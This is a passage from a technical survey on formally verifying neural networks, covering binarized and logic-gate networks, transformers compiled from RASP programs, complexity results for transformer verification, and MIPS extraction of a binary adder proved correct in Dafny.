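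A larger network also needed lower thresholds. With a threshold of 3, a neuron checks whether at most 3 of its inputs are 1, so the solver can fix the output as soon as it finds four 1s. With a threshold of 148, it may have to determine many more inputs first. Jia and Rinard penalised high thresholds during training and lowered the average from 148 to 2.7. On digits, the average solving time fell from about 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same penalty cut accuracy from 53.9% to 35.2%.

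All these networks were equally discrete, which made exact Boolean reasoning possible, but their solving times differed by factors of several hundred thousand. Sparse connections and low thresholds made solving fast.

Jia and Rinard also compared their networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, which Xiao and colleagues had trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the results for the larger architecture, with the binarized network first in each pair. The permitted change is a fraction of the full brightness range.

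| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Seconds per image | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.11 / 157 | 97.5% / 99.0% | 91.7% / 95.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.12 / 204 | 96.4% / 97.5% | 77.6% / 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.18 / 366 | 47.4% / 61.4% | 30.5% / 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.18 / 422 | 35.0% / 42.8% | 22.6% / 19.8% |

The binarized networks were less accurate in every row. They had a larger proved share in two rows, but in both, the real-valued verifier timed out on some images (24% in the second row), so the real-valued networks' true share could be higher. Jia and Rinard took the real-valued figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the experiments. Real-valued verifiers have also become much faster since then, so we can't infer how large the advantage is today from these ratios of over a thousand.

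Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested binarized networks on digit recognition and aircraft collision-avoidance control. They concluded that the shorter verification times might justify the difficulty of training them. Binarized networks can still be hard for some tools to verify, as the unproved traffic-sign queries in the 2026 competition showed.

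### Proofs that a separate program can check

A proof about a binarized network uses only logical steps, so it avoids the rounding errors that Manino and colleagues studied. A solver can record these steps for another program to check. Yang and colleagues built a solver that does this and a checker that they formally verified down to its machine code.

The benchmark contained 960 robustness queries. In 125 of these, no permitted change to the input altered the label. The solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. With the best existing alternative, a checker confirmed 77. The work also exposed a subtle bug in the solver that would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. These checked proofs are close to the kind that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. According to Yang and colleagues, no fully verified checker existed for the usual real-valued verifiers in 2025.

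In the other 835 queries, at least one permitted change altered the label. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of these counterexamples by adding random constraints, each of which removes about half of those remaining, until few enough are left to list. If 50 remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2^10, or 51,200. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They produced checked results for 86% of the counting queries. Dividing such a count by the number of permitted inputs estimates how often the network fails if all of them are equally likely, which is an average-case claim.

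### Networks made of logic gates

In a logic-gate network, each neuron takes two bits from the previous layer and applies one of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits. The connections are usually random and fixed, so training only has to choose each neuron's gate. Gradient descent can't make this choice directly, because there are no intermediate gates between, for example, AND and OR.

During training, each neuron therefore computes a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, with weights from a softmax. The gates also have to accept fractions, so AND becomes a × b and OR becomes a + b − a × b. Suppose a neuron gives AND a weight of 0.9 and OR a weight of 0.1. On inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the mixture gives 0.1. After training, the designer keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which here is AND, so the output becomes 0. The last layer has a group of gates for each class,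 and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

The finished network is an ordinary digital circuit. Each AND gate with inputs a and b and output c needs three clauses: "not c or a", "not c or b" and "c or not a or not b". Only the final vote requires counting.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this to prove global properties. Their formula contains two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x′. Writing f for the network's answer and κ for a confidence threshold, the specification is:

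if x and x′ are similar and the confidence on x is above κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

Confidence is the number of 1s for the winning class divided by the number of 1s for all classes. If one class has 90 and the other has 30, the confidence is 75%. The SAT solver Kissat searches for a pair of inputs that violates the specification. If it proves that no such pair exists, the specification holds for every pair of valid inputs, however far they are from the training data.

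Kresse and colleagues divide each numerical feature's range into buckets and encode the bucket as a row of bits. With five buckets, the third is 11100 and the fourth is 11110, so moving to the next bucket changes one bit. For fairness, two inputs are similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. For robustness, two inputs are similar if their categorical features match and each numerical feature differs by at most ε buckets.

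They used five tabular datasets: German Credit (1,000 people), Law School (21,982), Adult (income; 46,033), COMPAS (criminal reoffending; 60,798) and a version of the income task with five brackets (195,665). Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and they trained five networks of each size. For each network, they searched for the lowest κ at which the property held, to within 0.05, with a time limit of eight hours.

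The fairness searches for gender and ethnicity succeeded for every network on four of the datasets. On German Credit, they timed out for nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit is the smallest dataset, but it has 16 features, while the others have seven to nine. Each fairness query took less than 10 seconds for one of the largest COMPAS networks and one of the smallest German Credit networks.

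A high threshold can make this kind of guarantee vacuous, since the specification holds trivially if no input reaches the required confidence. For fairness, Kresse and colleagues confirmed that some valid input reached each threshold they found. But for robustness on the Adult task with ε at 4 or 5, no valid input reached the threshold, so the proof did not cover any actual prediction.

Much of the difficulty came from the final vote. On Adult, widening the last layer increased solving time substantially, whereas adding gates to earlier layers made little difference. But the wider last layer also gave better accuracy, 83.4% compared with 82.6% when the extra gates went into earlier layers.

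These results don't establish how much easier logic-gate networks are to verify than ordinary ones. Kresse and colleagues matched or exceeded the accuracy that Athavale and colleagues reported for real-valued networks, although COMPAS required more than 100 gates per layer. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier running times, so they left out a direct comparison. Biswas and Rajan reported only counterexamples and timeouts for real-valued networks on similar tasks, but they required fairness at every confidence level, a stricter property that may often be false.

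### The worst case stays hard

A Boolean formula can be written as a logic-gate network with one gate for each operation, plus gates that pass a bit along. Deciding whether the network can output 1 is then the same as deciding whether the formula can be true, which is NP-complete. Binarized networks can also represent Boolean formulas, because a neuron with a threshold of 1 computes OR, and one whose threshold equals its number of inputs computes AND.

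When Katz and colleagues encoded 3-SAT as a real-valued network, they needed extra conditions to rule out fractional inputs. Here the inputs are already bits, so those conditions are unnecessary and a hard case is easier to build.

Networks that use several bits per number are also difficult to verify in practice, because rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase, which methods based on linear expressions handle badly. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, therefore used a solver that operates on bits. On a 6-bit digit network with 52,650 parameters, they settled all 99 queries when each pixel could change by up to 1, but only 54 of 97 when the limit was 4. The best earlier encoding had settled 92 and 1 of these queries, respectively.

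Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard under certain conditions. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in NP.

The theorem applies only when the specification allows bitwise operations, which apply AND, OR or NOT to all the bits of a number at once. The problem must also give the number of bits as an ordinary numeral, so that a short description can call for very long numbers. For example, the seven-digit numeral "1,000,000" can call for numbers a million bits long.

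The proof uses these long numbers to encode formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". If a formula must hold for every value of 20 Boolean variables, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations to check. The proof assigns each combination its own bit position, so a single bitwise operation can check them all. The numbers in a network that runs on 8-bit hardware are too short for this construction.

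In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue that many people have misunderstood the result. They prove that verification is NP-complete if the network is already stored in its final precision, whether the specification uses linear inequalities or bitwise operations. If the input is instead a full-precision network and a separate bit width, verification is still NP-complete for linear specifications but becomes PSPACE-hard for bitwise ones. Verifying a quantized network as deployed is therefore in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying a real-valued network.

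### What fixing the gates costs

Replacing each soft mixture with a single gate can change what the network does. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report that this step lowered the accuracy of standard logic-gate networks by about 3% on CIFAR-10, but only slightly on MNIST and similar datasets. The drop on CIFAR-10 was larger in deeper networks. The researchers reduced it by 98% by adding random noise to the gate weights during training and using only one gate per neuron to compute the output, which made training much closer to the conditions in which the network would run. In *LILogic Net* (2025), the drop in accuracy shrank as each mixture came closer to a single gate, and ended below 0.1 percentage points.

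A small loss doesn't mean the resulting circuit is the best available. Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that an optimal soft network, with every gate arbitrarily close to a single choice, can still turn into a circuit that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount.

Small deviations can add up across a chain of gates. Suppose each of 1,000 gates gives a weight of 0.999 to passing its input along and 0.001 to always outputting 0. If the chain starts with 1, the soft output is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, which rounds to 0. The circuit made by keeping the heaviest choice at every gate outputs 1. If the right answer is 0, only the soft network is right, although changing one gate to "always 0" would correct the circuit. Similarly, Gerlach found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that how evenly a gate's weight was spread across its choices had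 little to do with how much committing it to one choice changed the network's performance.

Such a discrepancy would invalidate a proof that had to carry over from the circuit to the soft network, but here only the circuit runs. Kresse and colleagues fixed the gates before measuring accuracy and proving properties, so the network N and the program P are the same object and there is no equivalence gap. Fixing the gates may reduce accuracy, but it can't invalidate a proof about the resulting circuit.

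## Transformers compiled from programs or trained to be programs

Transformers can also be discrete programs, or close to them. Researchers have compiled small programs into transformer weights, and they have trained transformers under constraints that let them extract a program from the trained model. Attention is the main obstacle, since softmax only approximates the hard attention that a program uses.

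### From three lines of code to weights

RASP is a small programming language, introduced by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav in 2021, whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Every variable holds one value for each position in the input. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. Select compares every pair of positions and records which pairs pass a test. Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to one attention head, a single unit of an attention layer.

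This program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x:

```
hits  = (tokens == "x")
sofar = select(indices, indices, <=)
share = aggregate(sofar, hits)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the first line's values over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

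*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, and the paper's main example is a version of this program. The compiler requires the alphabet and the maximum input length in advance, so that it can list every value a variable might take. It then gives each variable its own entries in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each position. Here the list has 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, mostly by using a 1 to mark the letter and its position, and the other two hold "hits" and "share".

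The compiled network has four layers, alternating between attention and feed-forward, and the first and last do nothing. The second layer writes a 1 into the "hits" entry wherever the letter is x. The third, an attention layer, carries out the select and the aggregate. Its weights contain a table with a 1 for every selected pair of positions and a 0 for every other. Because the network stores each position as a single 1 among zeros, multiplying by the table looks up the entry for each pair, which becomes the attention score.

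Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before softmax. At the third letter of "xacx", the first three letters score 100 and the fourth scores 0. A marker at the start of every input scores 50, so it gets significant attention only when the program selects nothing. Each selected letter gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3. The marker gets about 6 × 10^−23 and the fourth letter about 10^−44, which are too small to change the result in 32-bit arithmetic.

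### What guarantees that the weights are right

The argument for trusting Tracr's output rests on how Tracr builds the network. Tracr translates each operation in the program into a block of weights from a hand-made library. The blocks write to separate entries, so they can't overwrite each other's results, and each block runs after the ones it depends on. If every block computes its operation correctly, the network computes the program.

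However, some blocks only approximate their operation. For numerical variables, a feed-forward block sorts its input into buckets and returns one output per bucket, so it relies on inputs being near the values Tracr built it to handle, which can be close together. For example, to count selected positions, one attention head computes 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, and the next layer recovers w. Counts of 9 and 10 give 0.1 and about 0.091, but counts of 99 and 100 give 0.01 and about 0.0099, a gap about 90 times smaller.

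Informal arguments can also contain mistakes. Lindner and colleagues thank a reader for finding one in an earlier draft, in a construction for selecting positions that pass both of two tests. The corrected version adds the scores from the two tests, so a position that passes both gets 2 and any other position gets at most 1. The same sum can't reliably select positions that pass either test. After multiplication by 100, the scores are 200, 100 and 0, and softmax gives almost no weight to a position that passes one test if another passes both. Lindner and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, no single table of scores can select the positions that pass either of two tests on separate variables. Tracr doesn't accept combined tests, so programmers have to rewrite them.

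For very small inputs, exhaustive testing can replace the argument. Four letters in four positions give only 256 possible inputs, but with 100 positions there are about 10^60.

A machine-checked proof could cover longer inputs, but nobody seems to have published one for a RASP compiler. *TorchLean* (2026) provides some of the groundwork by translating networks into graphs with a precise meaning in Lean, so a proof can refer to exactly what a graph computes. Such a proof does not cover the fast routines that run on real hardware.

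*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a compiler that writes exact circuits into a trained language model without further training. The paper notes that Tracr depends on features many current models lack, such as constant offsets in the feed-forward layers, and assumes no normalisation between layers. Tracr's construction argument therefore doesn't apply to those models as it stands. Even for an exact circuit inside such a model, a proof about the circuit doesn't cover the rest of the model.

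Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the list of numbers into fewer entries and left all other weights unchanged. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 entries as with 14. A compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The original marked each item's destination with a single 1 among zeros, while the compressed network appeared to store it as one number. The construction argument no longer applies to a network compressed this way.

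*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a collection of 86 RASP programs that comes with more realistic compiled transformers. Each compressed network was trained to respond like the uncompressed one when its internal values are edited. This training compares more than the final answers, but it can't guarantee that the two networks match on every input.

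### How much attention leaks to other positions

Tracr can give selected positions a lead of 100 because it writes the weights itself. If the lead is smaller, the length of the input starts to matter. Suppose one position leads each of the other n − 1 by g before softmax. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so we can set the other scores to 0 and the leader's to g. The exponentials are then e^g for the leader and 1 for each of the others, which together receive a share of

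(n − 1) / (e^g + n − 1).

With g = 10, e^g is about 22,026. The other positions receive about 0.4% of the weight when n = 100 and 31% when n = 10,000.

If the stored values lie between 0 and 1, the head's output differs from the leader's value by at most this share. Suppose the leader stores a 1 and all the others store 0. The head returns 0.996 at length 100 and 0.69 at length 10,000, and both round to 1. At length 30,000 it returns 0.42, which rounds to 0. A correct proof for all inputs of up to 10,000 positions would not rule out this error.

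To keep the others' share at or below δ, the lead has to satisfy

g ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln((1 − δ)/δ).

For a share of 1%, that means a lead of 9.2 at length 100, 13.8 at length 10,000 and 18.4 at length one million. The required lead grows slowly but without limit, so any fixed lead eventually becomes too small. For example, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) constructs transformers in which, under hard attention, the right symbol's score is at least 1 higher than every other. A lemma extends the result to softmax, but only for inputs up to a certain length.

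### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, trace the problem to a lemma Hahn proved in 2020. The lemma assumes that the weights don't depend on the input length n, that the numbers encoding each position stay bounded, and that the steps between attention layers can't magnify differences without limit. Under these conditions, changing one input symbol changes any output by at most a constant divided by n, because the formula above gives even the leader a weight of about e^g/n when n is large. With hard attention, changing one symbol can switch an output from 0 to 1 at any input length.

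Every remedy that Yang and colleagues know of drops one of the assumptions:

- Dividing the scores by a temperature that falls as the input gets longer increases the leads.
- Position encodings that grow with the input have a similar effect.
- The original form of layer normalisation, a rescaling step in many transformers, can magnify very small differences.
- Extra layers can round away the errors, but they may have to grow with the input. Yang and colleagues prove that rounding to p bits with ℓ ReLU layers of width m requires (2m)^ℓ to be at least 2^p.

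If a program handles only bits, one of the first two remedies is enough to imitate it exactly. Suppose each position has to copy the previous position's bit. One head looks for the nearest even position and another for the nearest odd one, and each position uses whichever head finds its predecessor. Yang and colleagues choose scores that fall by at least 3 for every step away from the target. The total error is then at most 4e^−3, or about 0.20, at any length. A small feed-forward layer removes it by computing

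2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4),

which is exactly 0 for any x up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for any x from 3/4 upwards. The next layer starts with exact bits, so the error can't build up.

Averages such as 1/3 are harder because a general network's values don't come from a fixed finite set, so there may be nothing to round them to. Yang and colleagues instead bound how the error grows. If a layer's inputs are off by at most ε, its outputs are off by at most

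K x (n e^(−g/τ) + (x/τ) ε),

where g is the smallest lead, τ the temperature, x the largest input value (or 1, if that is larger) and K a constant for the network. The first term in the brackets is new leakage and the second is the inherited error, which the layer magnifies. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first term exponentially but increases the second only in proportion to 1/τ, so a low enough temperature always works. The 1/τ required is proportional to (1/g) log(nx/g), with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

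The softmax temperature may have to be very low, because in many published constructions the gap between the highest attention score and the others shrinks with input length n, for instance as 1/n or 1/n^3. At length 100 and temperature 1, a gap of 1/100 gives the top-scoring position 1.01% of the attention weight, compared with 1% if all positions were weighted equally.

Limited precision can also make softmax exactly hard. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that this happens when the lead g is large enough for e^−g to round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this requires a lead of about 104, so Tracr's lead of 100 is slightly too small, although the leftover weight is negligible. A proof that relies on this rounding holds only for the arithmetic it assumes.

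### Training a transformer to become a program

A compiler needs someone to write the program first. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen reversed this order with Transformer Programs. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), they trained a restricted transformer by gradient-based methods and then converted it into a readable program. The restrictions allow only weights that correspond to a valid RASP program with hard attention and categorical variables, which take values from a fixed list. Because the finished network translates directly into code, N and P are the same function, as with a logic-gate network. However, the restrictions prevent the network from working freely with real numbers.

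*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design with the Discrete Transformer, which does handle real numbers. It keeps separate numerical variables for each position, and each part of the network adds a new variable without changing the old ones. An attention head copies one number from one position. A small feed-forward network reads two numbers and computes a third. The final answer is a weighted sum of the variables.

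As in a logic-gate network, each choice starts training as a blend of the options. Zhang and colleagues divide the options' scores by a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1. If there are two options and their scores differ by 1, softmax gives the higher-scoring one about 52% of the weight at the starting temperature and 99.995% at the final one. Training also shifts gradually from softmax to sparsemax, which can give an option exactly zero weight. The prediction error fell first and the choices settled slightly later, so the network reached a blended solution before it became discrete.

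Zhang and colleagues then extract code from each part separately. They use validation data to test whether each attention head usually reads from a fixed number of positions back or usually picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each small feed-forward network, they record inputs and outputs and use the program PySR to search for a formula that fits. They work backwards from the final answer, dropping variables with small weights and replacing the rest with code.

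Some of these simplifications are safer than others. In the network for a bitwise AND task, one attention head matched neither pattern, but no later component used its output, so removing it could not change the answer. Dropping a variable because its weight is small can change the answer if the variable takes large values. Matching a pattern at most positions in a sample also does not establish what happens at the others.

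The tests of the Discrete Transformer used networks with one or two layers, and usually sequences of length 10. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 after rounding. They scored 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on checking balanced parentheses, 0.67 on a task called div_3 and 0.02 on a physics task called magnetic. MIPS, the method for recurrent networks, scored 1.00 on the same 20 tasks and on binary addition, but not on the other three. On five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, the Discrete Transformer's programs had root-mean-square errors from 0.0000004 to 0.009.

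These figures come from test data and don't give the worst-case error e that the margin lemma needs. For example, the root-mean-square error for finding the larger of two neighbouring numbers was 0.0021, which could also result from an error of 1 on about four outputs in a million.

Some of the extracted programs are simple enough to prove correct by hand. One task asks whether a bit differs from the previous one. With coefficients rounded to two decimals, the extracted program for bits a and b computes

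v = 3.57 (a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

and returns −0.56v + 0.17a + 0.17b. There are only four cases. The program returns 0.006 when both bits are 0, 0.995 when they differ and −0.014 when both are 1. Each result is within 0.015 of the right answer, so rounding always gives the correct bit, and the proof covers inputs of every length.

This proves the program P correct, but not the network N. Extending the proof to N would require showing that the attention head always reads the previous position and that the feed-forward network stays close enough to its formula in all four cases. For inputs of length 10, one could instead run the network on all 1,024 binary strings. Zhang and colleagues report their programs' test performance but give neither kind of proof.

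They also simplify the program to a + b − 2ab, which gives exactly the right bit in all four cases. Cleaning up coefficients like this can matter more when inputs are large. If a program for adding two numbers multiplied one of them by 1.0001 instead of 1, rounding the result would give the correct sum only while that number stayed below 5,000.

The architecture also limits what the network can learn. A small model failed to learn the parity of the last three bits when each of its feed-forward networks could read only two numbers, but succeeded when each could read three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

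### Having a program does not settle its properties

Even an exact program can be hard to analyse. Katz and colleagues showed this for networks with a fixed number of inputs by encoding 3-SAT. RASP programs can accept inputs of any length, which makes some questions about them undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

Many verification problems reduce to whether a model accepts any input at all. For example, to prove that a model rejects every badly formed message, we can ask whether it accepts any. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied this question for encoders, which are transformers that read a whole input and return one answer. They proved that the question is undecidable for a class of encoders with hard attention and sufficiently informative position encodings, even when the number of bits in each value grows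 only logarithmically with the input's length.

Setting a maximum length makes the question decidable. It is then NP-complete if running time is measured against the maximum length itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if running time is measured against the number of digits needed to write that length down. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems take at least exponential time to solve. Fixed-width arithmetic, which real hardware uses, also makes the question decidable, because there are only finitely many position encodings and they eventually repeat, but the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard. These results don't rule out a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer.

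B-RASP is a dialect of RASP in which every variable is true or false. Its attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that passes a test and computes a bit from the values there, or uses a default if no position passes. B-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of inputs as transformers whose heads each read a single position. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every b comes right after an a", can also describe exactly these sets.

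*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a B-RASP program accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. Solving it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the program. The proof uses programs that accept only inputs that list numbers in counting order. One example accepts only inputs that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, with a separator after each. At each separator, the program finds the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one.

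The program stays small, but the shortest input it accepts contains 2^n n-bit numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues raise the length of the shortest accepted input to at least 2^(2^n) symbols by making the program also compare each symbol with the one at the same count in the previous round. For n = 10, that length is a number with 309 digits, so testing would never reach such an input.

The table shows how the computational complexity of deciding whether any input is accepted depends on the description. The transformers in the fourth row can restrict attention to earlier or later positions and break ties by position, unlike the encoders above them.

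| Description | Cost of deciding whether it accepts any input |
|---|---|
| Encoders with hard attention and expressive position encodings | Undecidable |
| The same encoders with a maximum input length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoders in fixed-width arithmetic | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| B-RASP programs and transformers whose heads read one position | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Formulas in linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
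| Finite state machines | Polynomial time |
| C-RASP programs, which can count positions | Undecidable |

Translating a B-RASP program into temporal logic lowers the complexity of the question when measured against the size of the formula, but the formula can be exponentially longer than the program. An equivalent finite state machine can be doubly exponentially larger than the program. Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether two transformers of this kind accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. Proving that a program and a network are equivalent can therefore be very hard even when both are exactly discrete.

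No verifier can settle every question about C-RASP programs, but particular programs may still be easy to verify. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. A C-RASP program can check that brackets balance by counting them, accepting if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match at the end.

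To compare two programs, Jiang and colleagues translate both into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and run them side by side on the same input. A tool called Kind 2 then tries to prove that the programs agree on all inputs of every length, or to find an input on which they differ. They used it to search for smaller versions of known programs, with a limit of 300 seconds. They succeeded for 15 of 18 benchmark languages, and verification took a total of 10 to 91 seconds for each.

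Jiang and colleagues found these smaller programs by direct search, without training a transformer. Similar tools might also help with programs extracted from ordinary trained transformers, because *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) expresses such programs in a language called D-RASP and proves that part of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

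## A binary adder extracted from a recurrent network and proved correct

The Discrete Transformer is designed so that training pushes it towards a program. Some ordinary networks come close to a program without that pressure, and MIPS is meant to extract it after training. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies MIPS to 62 small tasks and gives a machine-checked proof for one of them, adding two binary numbers. The paper, which Tegmark co-authored, presents this work as a first step towards his proposal with Omohundro.

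MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The network's only memory is a short list of numbers, the hidden state. At step i it computes

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the new input, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output. The function f updates the memory and g reads the answer from it. Both stay the same at every step, so the network can process inputs of any length. For addition, each x_i is a pair of bits, one from each number, starting with the ones place. Each y_i should be the matching bit of the sum.

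### From hidden states to a carry rule

MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that can do the task. It tries larger and larger sizes, with five training runs for each, until one run scores 100% on a test batch of 65,536 samples. It then searches backwards for the smallest size that still manages this. For addition, it found a network with two numbers in memory and about thirty weights. (The paper's list of sizes gives this network a linear update and puts its four ReLUs in the readout. The labels must be swapped, because the same list has a network tracking a running maximum with a linear update and one stored number, which can't work.)

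The weights of such a network look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. If you double a stored number and halve every weight that multiplies it, the outputs don't change. MIPS uses such changes to put the weights into a standard form, and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. The rounding can change what the network computes, though only slightly.

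There are about 1.4 million possible sequences of up to ten pairs of bits, and each could leave the network in a different hidden state. Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states from the adder and found only four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits, at the corners of a parallelogram.

Nothing in the network indicates which cluster stands for which pair of bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This works for two bits, but four bits would give 16 clusters and about 20 trillion labellings.

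With four clusters and four possible input pairs, a lookup table of 16 rows describes every update. One of the two stored bits turns out to be the output and the other the carry. The old output has no effect on the next step, so the table depends only on the old carry and the two input bits, and in fact only on their total:

| Old carry plus the two input bits | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
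| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS then looks for a short formula for each column. Here it found these two lines of Python, in which c and d are the input bits, b is the carry and a is the output:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so the output is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The second line carries a 1 when at least two of them are 1. To add 3 and 1, or 011 and 001, the program works from the right, as in school addition but in base 2. The ones place gives 0 and carries 1, the twos place does the same, and the fours place gives 1. The answer is 100, which is 4.

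### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks failed to learn, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), lists which part of MIPS handled each task, and the successes are very uneven:

| How MIPS looks for the formula | Tasks | Solved |
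|---|---|---|
| Fitting a linear formula | 18 | 17 |
| Fitting a formula on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Searching through possible integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| No suitable method | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the successes are linear tasks, such as adding up the last five numbers or returning the number from three steps ago. Addition worked in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7, even though the carry rule is nearly the same.

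Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways MIPS fails, one of which is noise. For the task |current number| − |previous number|, the hidden states are close to those of a finite state machine, but a few entries in the lookup table are the wrong integer. A person could guess the intended formula from the table, but MIPS finds none because it requires a formula to fit the table exactly.

The other is continuous computation. Some networks store information in quantities that vary smoothly, so there is no finite set of clusters to find. Michaud and colleagues say this is why their method failed on the majority tasks, where the network must report the most frequent number. They suggest adding floating-point variables to the recovered programs, which is roughly what the Discrete Transformer later did.

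An extracted program can be hard to read but easy to prove correct if it has structure that a verifier can exploit. Without the simplification step, MIPS recovered a program for the sum of the last five numbers that has five variables and lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". The proof is easy because every line is linear, so the effects of separate inputs add up. Given a single 1 followed by zeros, the program returns 1 five times and then 0, with every variable back at its resting value. Each input therefore counts towards exactly five sums, for sequences of any length.

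### What the Dafny proof covers

The binary adder was the only one of the 32 programs that came with a formal proof. Michaud and colleagues translated it from Python into Dafny by hand and added a specification and the intermediate statements that Dafny needed to complete the proof.

The main requirement is that the program's output equal the sum given by Dafny's own addition on 10-bit numbers. This is addition modulo 1,024, so the final carry is dropped and 1,023 + 1 gives 0. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Here, the invariant specifies the carry in terms of the previous position's input bits and output bit.

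The Dafny code requires both inputs to have exactly ten bits, so the proof covers 2^20 (1,048,576) pairs. This is narrower than the paper's claim that the proof shows the adder is correct for any binary numbers, not just those in the test set. The proof also covers only the Dafny version of the program. Someone still has to check that the Python version and the network do the same thing. This is easy for the Python version, which is a dozen lines long, but much harder for the network.

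A million pairs is few enough to test them all. Both the program and the network could do this quickly, with the network needing about ten million very small updates. If the network gave the right answer every time, that would prove it correct on all 10-bit inputs, in the arithmetic it actually uses, without any need for the recovered program. The original test batch covered at most a sixteenth of the pairs.

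For 10-bit inputs, then, the Dafny proof establishes less than an exhaustive test of the network could. Its advantage is that the reasoning extends to longer inputs, where exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible but the proof of the program barely changes. Suppose that after i positions the first i bits of the two numbers add up to

Y + 2^i b,

where Y is the number formed by the output bits so far and b is the carry. The next position adds 2^i times its two input bits. By the table above, the old carry plus those two bits equals the new output bit plus twice the new carry. So the new total is the longer output plus 2^(i+1) times the new carry, which is the same statement one position further on. This proves the program correct at every length.

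### Extending the proof to the network

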